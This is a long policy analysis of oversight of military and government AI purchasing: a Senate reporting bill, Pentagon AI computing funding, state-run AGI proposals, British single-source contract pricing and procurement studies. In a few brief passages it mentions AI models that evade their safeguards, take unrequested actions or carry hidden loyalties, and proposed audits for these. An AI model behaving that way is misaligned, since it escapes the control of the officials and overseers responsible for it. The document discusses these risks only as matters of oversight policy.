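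Companies may not want to test any of this, because they watched the Pentagon exclude Anthropic over a contract clause and the order threatens the same kind of loss. In November the White House counsel, Will Scharf, also told agencies to get his office's approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). Oracle, one of the eight companies with an agreement for classified networks, may provide an early sign of how suppliers will behave. Its executives testified about health records software for veterans the week before the order, and its co-founder Larry Ellison is due to do so on 10 December.

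### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, are sponsoring the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would have AI suppliers report regularly to the Pentagon, even without a request. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that Banks supports the bill to stop foreign spies from stealing American technology, while Gillibrand supports it because she thinks the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without basic safeguards.

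The bill would give the Defense Secretary 180 days to write the regulations, which would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100m or more, subject to some other conditions. Those companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for. They would also face three deadlines:

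- 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model, counting from when the company discovers that the problem is material;
- at least every 90 days, a certificate that everything they have submitted is still accurate and complete.

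The threshold could defeat the bill's purpose. The 2025 agreements easily meet it if the regulations count their ceilings, but none would come close if the regulations count only obligations. In that case, the Pentagon could avoid the threshold by committing money in small amounts.

The seven-day deadline begins only when a company decides that a fault is material, so a company could take two months to decide and still report on time. Suppliers also cannot report faults they never see, which will often be the case on classified networks. The bill would therefore work better for reporting theft and flaws that companies find in their own testing.

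The 90-day certificate may be the most useful part of the bill. A company that knowingly signed a false one could face a fraud claim, much as a supplier can over false cost data, so someone senior would have to check it first. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, which has few staff to read them and would decide what to do about them. Unless the final text also sends them to Congress or GAO, the bill would give the Pentagon better information without helping those who oversee it.

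The bill was still a proposal in October. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it, although its sponsors could reintroduce it or attach it to an annual defence authorisation act, the usual route for such Pentagon rules. Legislators have also proposed checks on awards in the fiscal 2027 defence legislation. These include a code of conduct for staff at the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to and invests in defence suppliers.

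### White House rules that leave out secret systems

The White House budget office issued rules for buying AI in an April 2025 memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Agencies must, for example, guard against becoming dependent on one supplier and stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. GAO reviewed AI purchases against the memorandum this year, including the Pentagon's.

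The rules exempt national security systems, which federal law defines broadly. The definition covers systems used for intelligence work or for commanding troops and weapons, and any system that handles classified information, but not routine administrative software. A Pentagon office that buys a chatbot to draft personnel letters should therefore follow the rules, but an office that buys the same model for a secret network need not. Officials can still write similar terms into a classified agreement, and OpenAI's published account suggests that its agreement has some of its own, but no White House official has to check them.

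### Suing for the contracts

Much of what the public knows about the AI agreements comes from people who sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's records. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond but often takes far longer, and the requester can sue once the deadline passes. A judge can set a timetable, read disputed papers in private and make the agency justify each redaction. But judges rarely overrule officials on what is a military secret.

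The Intercept sued and obtained the text of the 2025 agreements and part of OpenAI's amended contract within about a year of the first signing. That is quick for secret programmes; the public waited more than six years for a redacted copy of the Trailblazer audit.

A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit can show what the parties agreed to, except where officials have redacted it, but not whether they kept to the agreement. Records held only by a company, such as the output of OpenAI's safety classifiers, are usually out of reach because the Act covers agencies, not their suppliers. Someone must also have the money and patience to sue.

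Anthropic's lawsuits revealed how officials reasoned, which the disclosure suits have not. To defend the exclusion, the government had to file its internal papers, and Judge Lin could compare them with the statute. But a supplier sues only after the relationship has broken down, and the eight companies now on the classified networks have a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the Pentagon.

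## Government-owned AI computing and proposals for a state-run AI project

The Pentagon's deals with AI companies have mostly been for access to their technology. A government that does not want to depend on suppliers can instead own the technology. It can own the computers, own the model or employ the people who build the model, and it can do any one of these without the others.

| Arrangement | Who owns the computers | Who owns the model | Example |
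|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access | A cloud company or the developer | The developer | OpenAI's service on classified networks |
| Running a company's model on state machines | The government | The developer | An OpenAI model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos |
| Training specialised models in a state laboratory | The government, or a company that shares them | Usually the government or the laboratory's contractor | Scientific models under the Genesis Mission |
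| A state-run frontier project | The government | The government | None so far |

Owning the computers would protect the Pentagon if a cloud company cut off service or raised prices. It would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because Claude would refuse the same requests on government-owned computers.

### The $46bn request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46bn for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. That is more than 50 times the combined ceiling of the four prototype agreements of 2025. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls the military's practice of buying AI chips in scattered clusters "fiscally unsustainable". The money would pay for a central computing backbone, regional centres at home and abroad near the commands that direct operations, and small data centres in containers that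 troops can move.

The largest part the Pentagon has described is the $29.5bn AI Arsenal initiative. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, it would build hardened data centres at several sites at once, cleared for the most sensitive intelligence, and fill them with a first fleet of chips and supercomputers. An official said the government would own the equipment, which would support AI across the federal government. A separate line of $4.2bn would buy sovereign AI equipment for the department. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* found that this line had no earlier funding and no named agency to manage it. If both sums belong to the $46bn and do not overlap, the remaining $12bn or so is in other accounts.

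Defence Blog takes "sovereign" computing to mean computing that the government owns and controls outright, but the Pentagon's own description includes investment in "contractor owned contractor operated" facilities. The description omits the split between the two kinds and who would run the government-owned centres. These details matter for oversight because auditors would have far less to check if a company sold computing at a fixed price than if it ran a government centre at cost.

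The Pentagon mentions training once, saying the regional centres would support "a strategic training core", without saying how large it would be or whether it would train new models from scratch or adapt existing ones. Adapting seems more likely given the budget. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50bn to $60bn. At that price the whole $46bn would buy less than one gigawatt, spread over many sites, while the leading companies are building a gigawatt or more in one place. A frontier model also needs several hundred highly paid researchers, whereas the request is for buildings and machines. A modest training core would still be useful, because the military could adapt commercial models to secret data without sending the data to a supplier.

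Two smaller requests accompany the $46bn: $500m for projects under Hegseth's AI strategy and $2.4bn for "AI-enabled deterrence". The public document contains one short sentence describing the deterrence request, followed by a note that the details are classified.

### Money outside the yearly budget

The Pentagon gets most of its money from an annual appropriations bill. Committees in both chambers hold hearings, compare the request with last year's spending and attach conditions, and the bill normally needs some minority-party votes to pass the Senate. The Pentagon instead put the entire $46bn into a separate request for $350bn of "mandatory" money, which Congress would have to pass by reconciliation. That procedure lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority, as MeriTalk explains, and Republicans used it in 2025 to give defence about $150bn. That money stays available until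 2029, so the Pentagon does not have to return to Congress each year to justify spending the rest.

The Pentagon argues that this gives it the flexibility to make large, one-off investments. Appropriators of both parties disliked the approach. Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the House defence spending panel, said her committee would have no say over the money and that the Pentagon had taken ten months to explain how it would spend the 2025 sum, according to The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending*. Ken Calvert, the panel's Republican chairman, was also worried that the mandatory request included top-priority programmes, as MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Warn Pentagon Reconciliation Plan Could Undermine Oversight* reports. The House committee's report called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", as quoted in MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

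The same report gives an example of what the yearly review can catch. The Pentagon said its ordinary budget would buy 32 F-35 fighters, but committee staff found that officials had credited all the expected savings from a long-term contract to that half of the request. The contract also covered the mandatory half, and Congress had not been asked to authorise it. Without the savings, the ordinary budget would buy six aircraft. The committee was considering only the ordinary budget, so the AI computing request did not get that kind of scrutiny.

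The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also objects on practical grounds that stopgap funding bills, which Congress passes when it misses its deadlines, do not extend mandatory programmes, and that almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had obligated only half the money. Slow spending is a weak criticism of a data centre, which takes years to build. One-off funding also suits a building better than it suits missiles, which the military has to keep buying. But AI chips become outdated within a few years and electricity is a continuing cost, so a $46bn computing estate would need yearly funding soon after it opened.

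On 16 November 2026 the Senate committee released its own bill, which moved nearly $69bn of the mandatory request into the ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary by its Republican majority, lists $40.6bn for long-term munitions contracts, $9.4bn for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7bn for the F-35 among the main items. That leaves about $13bn, some of which went to drones. Even the full $13bn would have covered less than a third of the $46bn for AI computing.

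The committee objected that the Space Force had given SpaceX two contracts worth $6.45bn together without real competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), and section 8127 of the bill would limit spending on such awards. An agency could still use mandatory funds for a contract that the annual bill would restrict, unless Congress wrote the same limit into a reconciliation law. House Appropriations Committee Democrats wanted to apply their committee's usual guardrails to mandatory funds.

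By early December Congress had appropriated none of the $46bn. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350bn bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Rainey's *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (2026) reported in October that Pentagon officials had already begun planning for about $1.1 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion. On 2 December Trump insisted that his request "cannot be cut!", but Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* describes the reconciliation bill as apparently at a dead end. The two chambers had not agreed on totals for the ordinary budget either, and the stopgap law funding the government runs out on 11 December. Once Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, a Republican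 party-line bill cannot pass. The Pentagon could request the computing again in its ordinary budget, which would give the appropriators the review they wanted.

### State laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department has owned advanced computers for decades. Contractors run 16 of its 17 national laboratories on government-owned sites, an arrangement that began when universities and companies ran the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories. The contractors hire the staff and manage the work. The department pays their costs, plus a fee that depends partly on a yearly performance grade.

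This lets the government replace the manager and keep the laboratory. In 2014 a drum of nuclear waste, wrongly packed by Los Alamos, burst in an underground store in New Mexico. The department withheld most of that year's fee, later put the contract out to bid, and a new operator took over in 2018. The change was only partial, because the University of California belonged to both the old and new consortia. Very few organisations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, and even fewer could run a frontier AI laboratory. State ownership has not made supervision easy either, as GAO has listed the department's contract management among the government's high-risk areas since 1990.

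In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratory equipment into one platform, and to use it to train AI models for science and build agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The models are meant for fields such as materials and fusion, and the order does not direct the department to build a general-purpose rival to ChatGPT or Claude.

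The mission depends heavily on companies. In December 2025 the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Such memorandums state an intention to work together and do not normally commit money. OpenAI had already agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories.

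Some of the new machines reverse the old model. In October 2025, an Energy Department official said that companies would supply the machines and capital for two AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge that use AMD chips, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. The government gets new computers quickly and with less public money, but Congress has a smaller budget line to question, and part of a national laboratory's computing serves a company's own projects. The order requires a yearly report on the mission to the president but not to Congress, although the department's budget still goes through the appropriators.

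### Proposals for a national project

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of thinking. The commission wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and did not ask for a state laboratory. It also wanted the Pentagon to give these companies' supplies its highest priority rating, which makes manufacturers fill those orders before others.

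The recommendation does not specify who would inspect the programme. The contracting authority it proposes would reduce one check, because a contract that binds the government for years leaves appropriators less to decide each year. The Senate committee made the same complaint about long-term munitions contracts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, described a more centralised version in a 2024 essay. He predicted that as AI approached superintelligence, Washington would bring the leading laboratories and cloud providers into a consortium under its direction. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* stresses that he expected companies to join voluntarily, and doubts that it will happen. Aschenbrenner's main argument is that private companies cannot stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing a model, and that technology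 this dangerous needs a military chain of command. For oversight, he relies largely on existing institutions: an elected president, Congress and the courts.

Some people on the left also support public ownership, but for different reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to a few very rich men. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he opposes a state rescue of the owners and worries that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state. That worry is hard to reconcile with nationalisation, since the security agencies would be the obvious customers of a nationalised laboratory. Senator Bernie Sanders would instead take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. That would probably give the government a decisive vote over their boards while leaving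 the companies to build the models.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought it unlikely on the current path, according to SoylentNews. In the same online discussion, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships was asked whether its contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon an AGI. She said no, because OpenAI decides which models it deploys. To anyone who thinks an elected government should make that decision, her answer is the strongest argument for state control. Officials may also try to get control without ownership, as Hegseth did when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

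The argument that a state project would be faster is less convincing. Such a project could obtain land, electricity and chips faster than a company, but the government can give companies the same help, as the commission proposed. State ownership might slow hiring, because federal law caps the pay that the government will reimburse under cost-based contracts at well under $1m a year and leading AI researchers earn much more. Agencies can make exceptions to the cap for scientists and engineers.

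### The case against one project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, tentatively concluded in December 2024 that the West should not have a single AGI project. Merging the companies would end the race between them, but it might speed up the race with China. They were unsure that it would improve security, since one project is easier to guard but a more valuable target, and governments could help companies guard their models without a merger. Their deciding concern was power, because several companies can check one another and the government, while whoever controlled a single project might have no rival.

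In 2025 Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden proposed safeguards against officials or executives using AI to seize power. They wanted developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, auditors to look for hidden loyalties in models, and several institutions to have access to the most capable systems. Training models to refuse would be hard to reconcile with a contract for a model that rarely refuses, unless the contract explicitly made an exception for coups. The other safeguards cost little compared with the computing, but they need auditors with clearance and a government willing to let them in.

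Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. They argued that China would not passively let the United States build a decisive advantage, and might sabotage the project. They preferred deterrence in which each side knows that the other can disable a dangerous AI project, with more transparency between them to prevent mistaken attacks. This would make foreign rivals the main outside check. Rivals might notice that a project was powerful, but they would have no reason to care whether Americans were overpaying for it or officials were misusing it at home. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies in general are misdirecting AI policy.

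The debate over a state-run AI project pays less attention to hidden failure than to hidden power, but earlier secret programmes suggest that hidden failure is at least as likely. With a single classified project, the same government would build, buy, test and use the model, and officials would have no rival model to compare it with. A weak model could pass its tests for years, much as Trailblazer continued despite a series of bad reviews. The state could reduce this risk by letting private developers continue alongside its own laboratory and having an independent office test both with the same hidden questions.

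The current administration shows little interest in taking over AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them when it announced the two measures in September 2026. A later government that wanted a state-run project could borrow from how Congress oversaw atomic energy after the war. In 1946 Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers and both parties, and required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee had cleared staff and could question a secret programme every year, which nobody in Congress had been able to do during the war. It also grew close to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977 after critics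 complained that it promoted nuclear power more than it supervised it.

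## Britain's contracts without competition

American law treats buying without competition as an exception, but British defence routinely buys about half of its equipment this way, because often only one company can build a submarine or maintain a missile. Britain accepts this and regulates the price of these contracts. According to Großwald's *UK MoD Statistics* (2026), 51% of the new contracts that the Ministry of Defence signed in the year to March 2026 had no competition, the highest share since 2015/16.

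### How the price is built

The idea of controlling profits on these contracts goes back to the 1960s, when the electronics company Ferranti had to repay £4.25m of excess profit on the Bloodhound missile. In 1968 the government and the defence industry agreed on a voluntary profit formula. The *Defence Reform Act 2014* (2014) replaced it with binding rules and a regulator, the Single Source Regulations Office (SSRO), which has to secure value for the taxpayer and a fair price for the supplier. The rules have since covered contracts worth £140.1bn, according to SSRO (2026).

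A government contract qualifies if it is for defence purposes, is awarded without competition and is worth at least £5m. Subcontracts can qualify from £25m. The price is the supplier's allowable costs plus a percentage for profit. To be allowable, a cost must be appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable in the circumstances, and the ministry can require the supplier to show that it is. On a submarine contract, for instance, the supplier should be able to claim rent on the shipyard but not on its airliner factory.

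The two sides work out the profit percentage in four steps. They start from a baseline rate. The SSRO calculates this rate every year from the profits of comparable companies, and the Defence Secretary confirms it. It has been 9.10% since 1 April 2026, up from 8.56%, according to the SSRO's *2026/27 baseline profit rate (BPR), capital servicing rates* (2026). The two sides then raise or lower the rate by up to a quarter of its value, depending on how much risk the supplier bears. Finally, they add any incentive for good performance and then an allowance for the capital the supplier has tied up in the work.

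Suppose the allowable costs are £100m, the supplier bears slightly more risk than usual, and the capital allowance is one percentage point. The table shows the price with no incentive, with the largest incentive the rules allowed until June 2026, and with the largest they allow now.

| | No incentive | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 9.10% | 9.10% | 9.10% |
| Risk adjustment (a tenth of the baseline) | 0.91% | 0.91% | 0.91% |
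| Incentive | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Capital allowance | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Profit rate | 11.01% | 13.01% | 21.01% |
| Price | £111.01m | £113.01m | £121.01m |

The effect of an overrun depends on the pricing method. If the job without an incentive ends up costing £150m, a supplier on a firm price still gets £111.01m and loses £39m. Another method reimburses the actual costs but bases the profit on the estimate, so the ministry pays £161.01m. The rules also permit a "cost-plus" method that applies the profit rate to the actual costs, for a total of £166.5m. American law bans this kind of percentage fee, so the British system relies much more on its test of reasonable costs, which is supposed to stop suppliers from padding the bill.

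### More profit for better work

The ministry changed the price rules in 2026 because it thought they rewarded suppliers regardless of results. Pollard (2026), the minister responsible for defence procurement, told Parliament that 47 of the 49 major programmes the government inherited were late and over budget. That figure includes competed programmes, so it does not measure the effect of the price rules, but controlling suppliers' profits does not make them deliver on time.

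Since 5 June, officials have been able to offer an incentive of up to ten percentage points, up from a limit of two, although the limit for subcontracts is still two. The ministry also plans to lower the starting profit on low-risk work and to pay an "innovation uplift" to firms that develop products with their own money.

The ministry could end up paying the extra for work it would have received anyway. SSRO's *Review of the Single Source Regulatory Framework* (2026), published in July, found that fewer than a fifth of contracts used the old incentive. It also found that officials granted higher profit for risk with little evidence that the supplier had taken on any. If they were generous with a risk adjustment worth about two points, they may also be too generous with ten.

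The ministry also said in May that it would raise the qualifying threshold from £5m to £25m, to spare small firms the paperwork, and promised the regulation before Parliament's summer break. At the end of July the £5m threshold was still in force. The SSRO calculated that a £25m threshold would have excluded 249 of the active contracts, or 58%, but only 2.4% of the money. It prefers £10m. It warned that contracts excluded by a higher threshold would lose the statutory controls on profit and cost, and that officials would have less data for comparing prices.

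### Reports that nobody checks

Suppliers must report their costs when a contract begins, at intervals while it runs and when it ends, with quarterly reports on the largest contracts. Big suppliers also report on their overheads and their plans for keeping factories open. The reports go into a database meant to help officials estimate what future equipment, such as submarines and missiles, should cost.

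Much of the data is poor. Of 610 contracts that had to break down their costs in a standard format, a third had all their costs reported on a single line. The SSRO also found that the ministry had verified only about a quarter of the data in contract reports, the lowest rate on record. On the A-12, the contractors' reports showed the overrun to anyone allowed to read them, but British officials often don't read their own contractors' reports, even though they are allowed to.

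The regulator, the SSRO, can do little about this. It cannot demand information beyond the standard reports, and the ministry decides whether to penalise a supplier that fails to file them. If the ministry and a supplier disagree over whether a contract qualifies at all, the SSRO can give an opinion but usually cannot settle the matter. It first asked for the power to settle such disputes in 2017, and the ministry agreed in principle in 2022.

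The regulator has more power over price. Either side can ask it to decide whether a cost was allowable or a profit rate correct, and its decision is legally binding. A separate mechanism, the final price adjustment, can reopen certain contracts after the work is done if the supplier's profit was far higher than planned. It can also protect a supplier from ruinous losses. The A-12's contractors, by contrast, needed Defense Secretary Cheney to agree to a bailout, and he refused.

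Secrecy does not by itself exempt a contract from the regime, which covers submarines and the nuclear deterrent. The public sees only totals, and the 2014 Act makes it a crime to disclose a supplier's confidential reports without authority. But a specialist regulator outside the buying team can still examine the price, a check that most of the American secret programmes lacked. The regulator's information is probably least complete on the most sensitive work, because suppliers keep material classified secret or above out of the online database.

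### Palantir's £240.6m agreement

Palantir, the American data company whose software made Claude available on the Pentagon's classified networks, has become one of the British military's main software suppliers. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence to develop AI for military planning and targeting. Palantir said it would invest up to £1.5bn in Britain, and the company and the ministry would look for military work worth up to £750m over five years.

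Three months later the ministry gave the company a contract without competition. The Ministry of Defence's *Transparency Notice* (2025) values the contract at £240.6m for the three years from April 2026. According to the notice, it covers licences and support for data analysis used in "live operational decision making". The previous three-year agreement, signed in 2022, was worth about £75m.

The ministry relied on two grounds in the Procurement Act 2023. The first applies when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the job and there is no reasonable alternative. The second applies when replacing an existing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. The ministry argued that only Palantir could license and fully support the systems the ministry already used. It said a new supplier would have to rebuild them, get them approved again for secret data and retrain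 staff, which would disrupt ongoing military operations.

The ministry's account is believable, given that the Pentagon took more than six months to move its classified work off Claude, but the ministry created this dependence itself. At the time of the 2022 award, the law allowed this kind of purchase only if the buyer had not artificially narrowed its requirements. *Land and Expand*, from the legal blog Empty City, asks what "decisions and indecisions" had left the ministry with only one possible supplier for that award. By 2025 the ministry was using the earlier contract to justify the next one, at more than three times the price. KBR got the same kind of head start from its planning order for Iraq's oil fields.

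Other critics object to Palantir's connections. Greenberg reports that the news site openDemocracy found Palantir had hired four former ministry employees before the new contract. Military suppliers routinely hire their customers' former employees, so these hires are weak evidence of favouritism. The ministry stated in its notice that it had prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment.

The notice appeared on 17 December and the ministry signed on 30 December, so rivals had less than two weeks, over Christmas, to object. Still, the public learned the price, the dates and the legal reasoning before the ministry signed. Anyone could request a redacted copy of the contract 90 days afterwards, whereas journalists had to sue the Pentagon for its AI agreements.

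### Does a commercial AI licence fall under the price rules?

As the 2014 Act is worded, its price regime should normally cover a commercial software licence that the ministry buys for defence purposes, without competition and for £5m or more. American law exempts commercial products from the requirement to supply certified cost data, but the British definition of a qualifying contract has no general exemption for them. Palantir's agreement is large enough to qualify even under the planned £25m threshold. However, the transparency notice does not mention the price regime, so it is unclear how the ministry checked the price.

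The cost formula works poorly for software. A developer that has already spent billions training a model can serve one more customer for very little, and it is unclear what share of the training cost is "attributable" to the British army. Since April 2024 officials have been able to use alternative methods, one of which accepts a commercial price if the product sells on an open market. This is sensible for an ordinary chatbot subscription, but it gives much less protection against overpaying when the supplier has adapted the product for secret military work, because few other customers are buying the same thing.

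Several kinds of AI purchase would fall outside the rules. If the ministry holds a competition among cloud companies and the winner supplies a model, the main contract does not qualify. A model that comes inside Palantir's software would be bought through a subcontract, which qualifies only if it is worth at least £25m and the company awarding it has given written notice. A civilian department's purchase of the same model for its own work would not qualify, because it is not for defence purposes.

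Civilian purchases may also become harder to see. A policy note of June 2026 made AI one of four sectors in which central departments should consider the Procurement Act's national security exemption, according to Mondaq's *UK Public Procurement*. For AI, the note covers hardware, systems tied to critical infrastructure and systems that use sensitive personal data, generally for purchases of £5m or more. Departments must justify each use of the exemption. An exempt contract is not subject to most of the Act, probably including the duty to publish a notice like Palantir's, and the defence price rules would not apply either.

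### The priority lane of 2020

Palantir began working with the National Health Service (NHS) in March 2020, under a £1 contract to help manage Covid-19 data. By the end of July, the government had awarded £10.5bn of pandemic contracts without competition. The defence price rules did not apply to any of the health purchases.

Protective equipment such as masks and gowns was the most urgent need. Thousands of companies offered to supply it, and officials set up a "high-priority lane" for offers that came through ministers' offices, members of Parliament, senior NHS staff and other officials. They considered these leads more credible. The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, compared the results in November 2020:

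| Route | Suppliers | Won contracts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority lane | 493 | 47 | 9.5% |
| Ordinary route | 14,892 | 104 | 0.7% |

A supplier in the lane was almost 14 times as likely to win a contract as one outside it. The comparison doesn't show how much of that was favouritism, since referred companies may have made better offers on average. Records of who referred each company and why could have settled the question, but the auditors found that officials had not always kept them. One company, PestFix, got into the lane by mistake.

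Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, challenged contracts with PestFix and the investment firm Ayanda Capital. In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the high-priority lane was unlawful. Mrs Justice O'Farrell accepted that officials had to buy quickly, but held that they still owed every supplier equal treatment. She found that a referral from an important person did not justify considering offers in the lane sooner. She made no formal order against the government because the two companies offered large quantities and would very likely have won contracts anyway.

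The American government bought its vaccines in the same emergency, but a regulator had to authorise each one before use. British officials had much less assurance about the masks and gowns they bought. The health department later wrote down £8.7bn of the £12.1bn it spent on protective equipment in the first year. About £4.7bn of the write-down came from market prices falling after the panic, and much of the rest was for equipment that was defective or that the NHS could not use.

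Getting money back has been difficult. In October 2025 the High Court ordered PPE Medpro, which had entered the lane after a Conservative peer approached ministers, to repay £122m for gowns it had not shown to be sterile. The company had filed for administration the day before.

Under the 2023 Act, a buyer that skips competition because of urgency must publish its reasons before it signs. The courts are now deciding how detailed those reasons must be. In a case against the London borough of Tower Hamlets, the High Court refused to throw out a challenge to an urgent award (Fitzgerald, Whittle and colleagues, 2026, *Procurement Pulse UK*). The judge thought it arguable that a notice is defective if it cites urgency without properly explaining the facts behind it.

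## What statistical studies say about competition, discretion and secrecy

Famous cases such as the British priority lane and the Manhattan Project are a skewed sample, because people remember them for how badly or how well they went. Economists have instead studied thousands of ordinary contracts. The better studies compare nearly identical contracts that a rule treats differently, such as those just above and just below a dollar threshold, so any difference in the results probably comes from the rule.

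### Why complicated work is hard to buy at a fixed price

The argument for paying a supplier's costs on complicated work comes from theory. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models a buyer who must decide how much to spend on a full design before hiring a contractor. A fixed price rewards savings but covers only the work written into the contract. If the design turns out to be wrong, the two sides have to renegotiate when the buyer can no longer easily switch contractors. Under cost reimbursement, the buyer pays for the change and the work goes on. Complex projects are expensive to specify and likely to change, so cost reimbursement suits them better. An earlier version, Bajari and Tadelis (1999), reached the same conclusion for work that is more valuable if it finishes sooner.

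This supports the way General Groves paid his contractors, and it helps explain why a price ceiling worked so badly for the Navy on the A-12. But the model draws on private construction, where buyers spend their own money and so have more reason than officials to monitor costs.

In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated that the cost of adapting highway paving contracts after signing averaged about 10% of the winning bid, far more than the distortions from weak competition or from bidders' private knowledge of their costs. Paving is a well-understood job, so the share is probably higher for new technology, though the study doesn't measure how much higher.

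### Advertising small military contracts

Pentagon officials had to advertise contracts online if they expected them to cost more than $25,000, and could choose whether to advertise smaller ones. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) used this rule to measure the effect of competition in about 86,000 fixed-price contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000, which the Army, Navy and Air Force awarded in fiscal 2015 to 2019. Officials advertised about 50% of contracts just above the threshold and 30% of those just below it, although a $26,000 contract is much like a $24,000 one.

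Contracts above the threshold drew about 0.36 more bids on average. The rule changed what officials did on only about one contract in five, so the effect of advertising any one contract must be several times larger. The researchers estimate about 2.3 extra bids, compared with an average of 3.5. Advertised contracts were also 6% cheaper at signing.

The advertised contracts were cheaper, but advertising raised the share that ran over cost by about seven percentage points, compared with an overall rate of about one in ten, and it also caused more delays. When the researchers compared contracts held by the same firm, the effect on overruns fell to 2.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Advertising therefore worsened performance mainly by bringing in new firms that bid low and performed poorly, rather than by making individual firms careless.

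The overruns and delays were concentrated in the most complex quarter of purchases. For simple goods such as fuel and lumber, advertising saved money overall, but for complex services the overruns cost more than the lower bids saved. Carril and colleagues calculated that advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones would save 1.5%, or $104m a year. They cite Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2021), which examined private building contracts, among earlier studies that found auctions can do worse than less competitive methods.

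These were small jobs that officials expected to take 54 days on average. "Complex" here includes housekeeping and running buildings, and the sample excludes research contracts and major weapons. Officials nearly always had to accept the lowest quote that met the specification. On larger purchases they can consider a bidder's record, which should screen out some weak firms, so the harm from extra bidders may be smaller there.

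### Discretion and corruption in Italy

An official who can choose which firms to invite may use that power to exclude bad suppliers or to help a friend. Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, looked for signs of both in more than 200,000 Italian contracts for public buildings and roads between 2000 and 2016. Italy's domestic intelligence agency searched police records for the winning firms' owners and managers, and flagged any firm linked to someone the police had investigated for corruption or related crimes. Flagged firms won 17% of the contracts. The researchers compared contracts the same public body had awarded by different methods, so that a persistently corrupt town council would not distort the results.

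Flagged firms were no more likely to win negotiated contracts, for which an official invites the bidders, than open ones, unless the official had invited fewer firms than the law normally requires. In those cases, they were 1.9 percentage points, or 11%, more likely to win. They were also one percentage point more likely to win contracts that officials scored partly on criteria other than price, some of them subjective. Officials who had been under investigation used these two methods more often than their colleagues.

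Italy changed its law to give officials more discretion, raising the value limit for negotiated contracts in steps. These contracts grew from 10% of the total in 2006 to 60% by 2012, and officials still invited the required number of firms in 83% of them. Decarolis and colleagues calculated that flagged firms' share of contracts barely rose as a result, while delays fell by 14%.

The comparison is weaker than the Pentagon one, because officials chose the method themselves and may have had reasons the data do not record. Urgency, rather than corruption, could explain a short list of bidders. A police investigation is also not a conviction. But intelligence officials told the researchers that investigations typically start with a complaint from a losing bidder. Contracts with few bidders produce few complaints, so the police probably miss more of the corruption in them.

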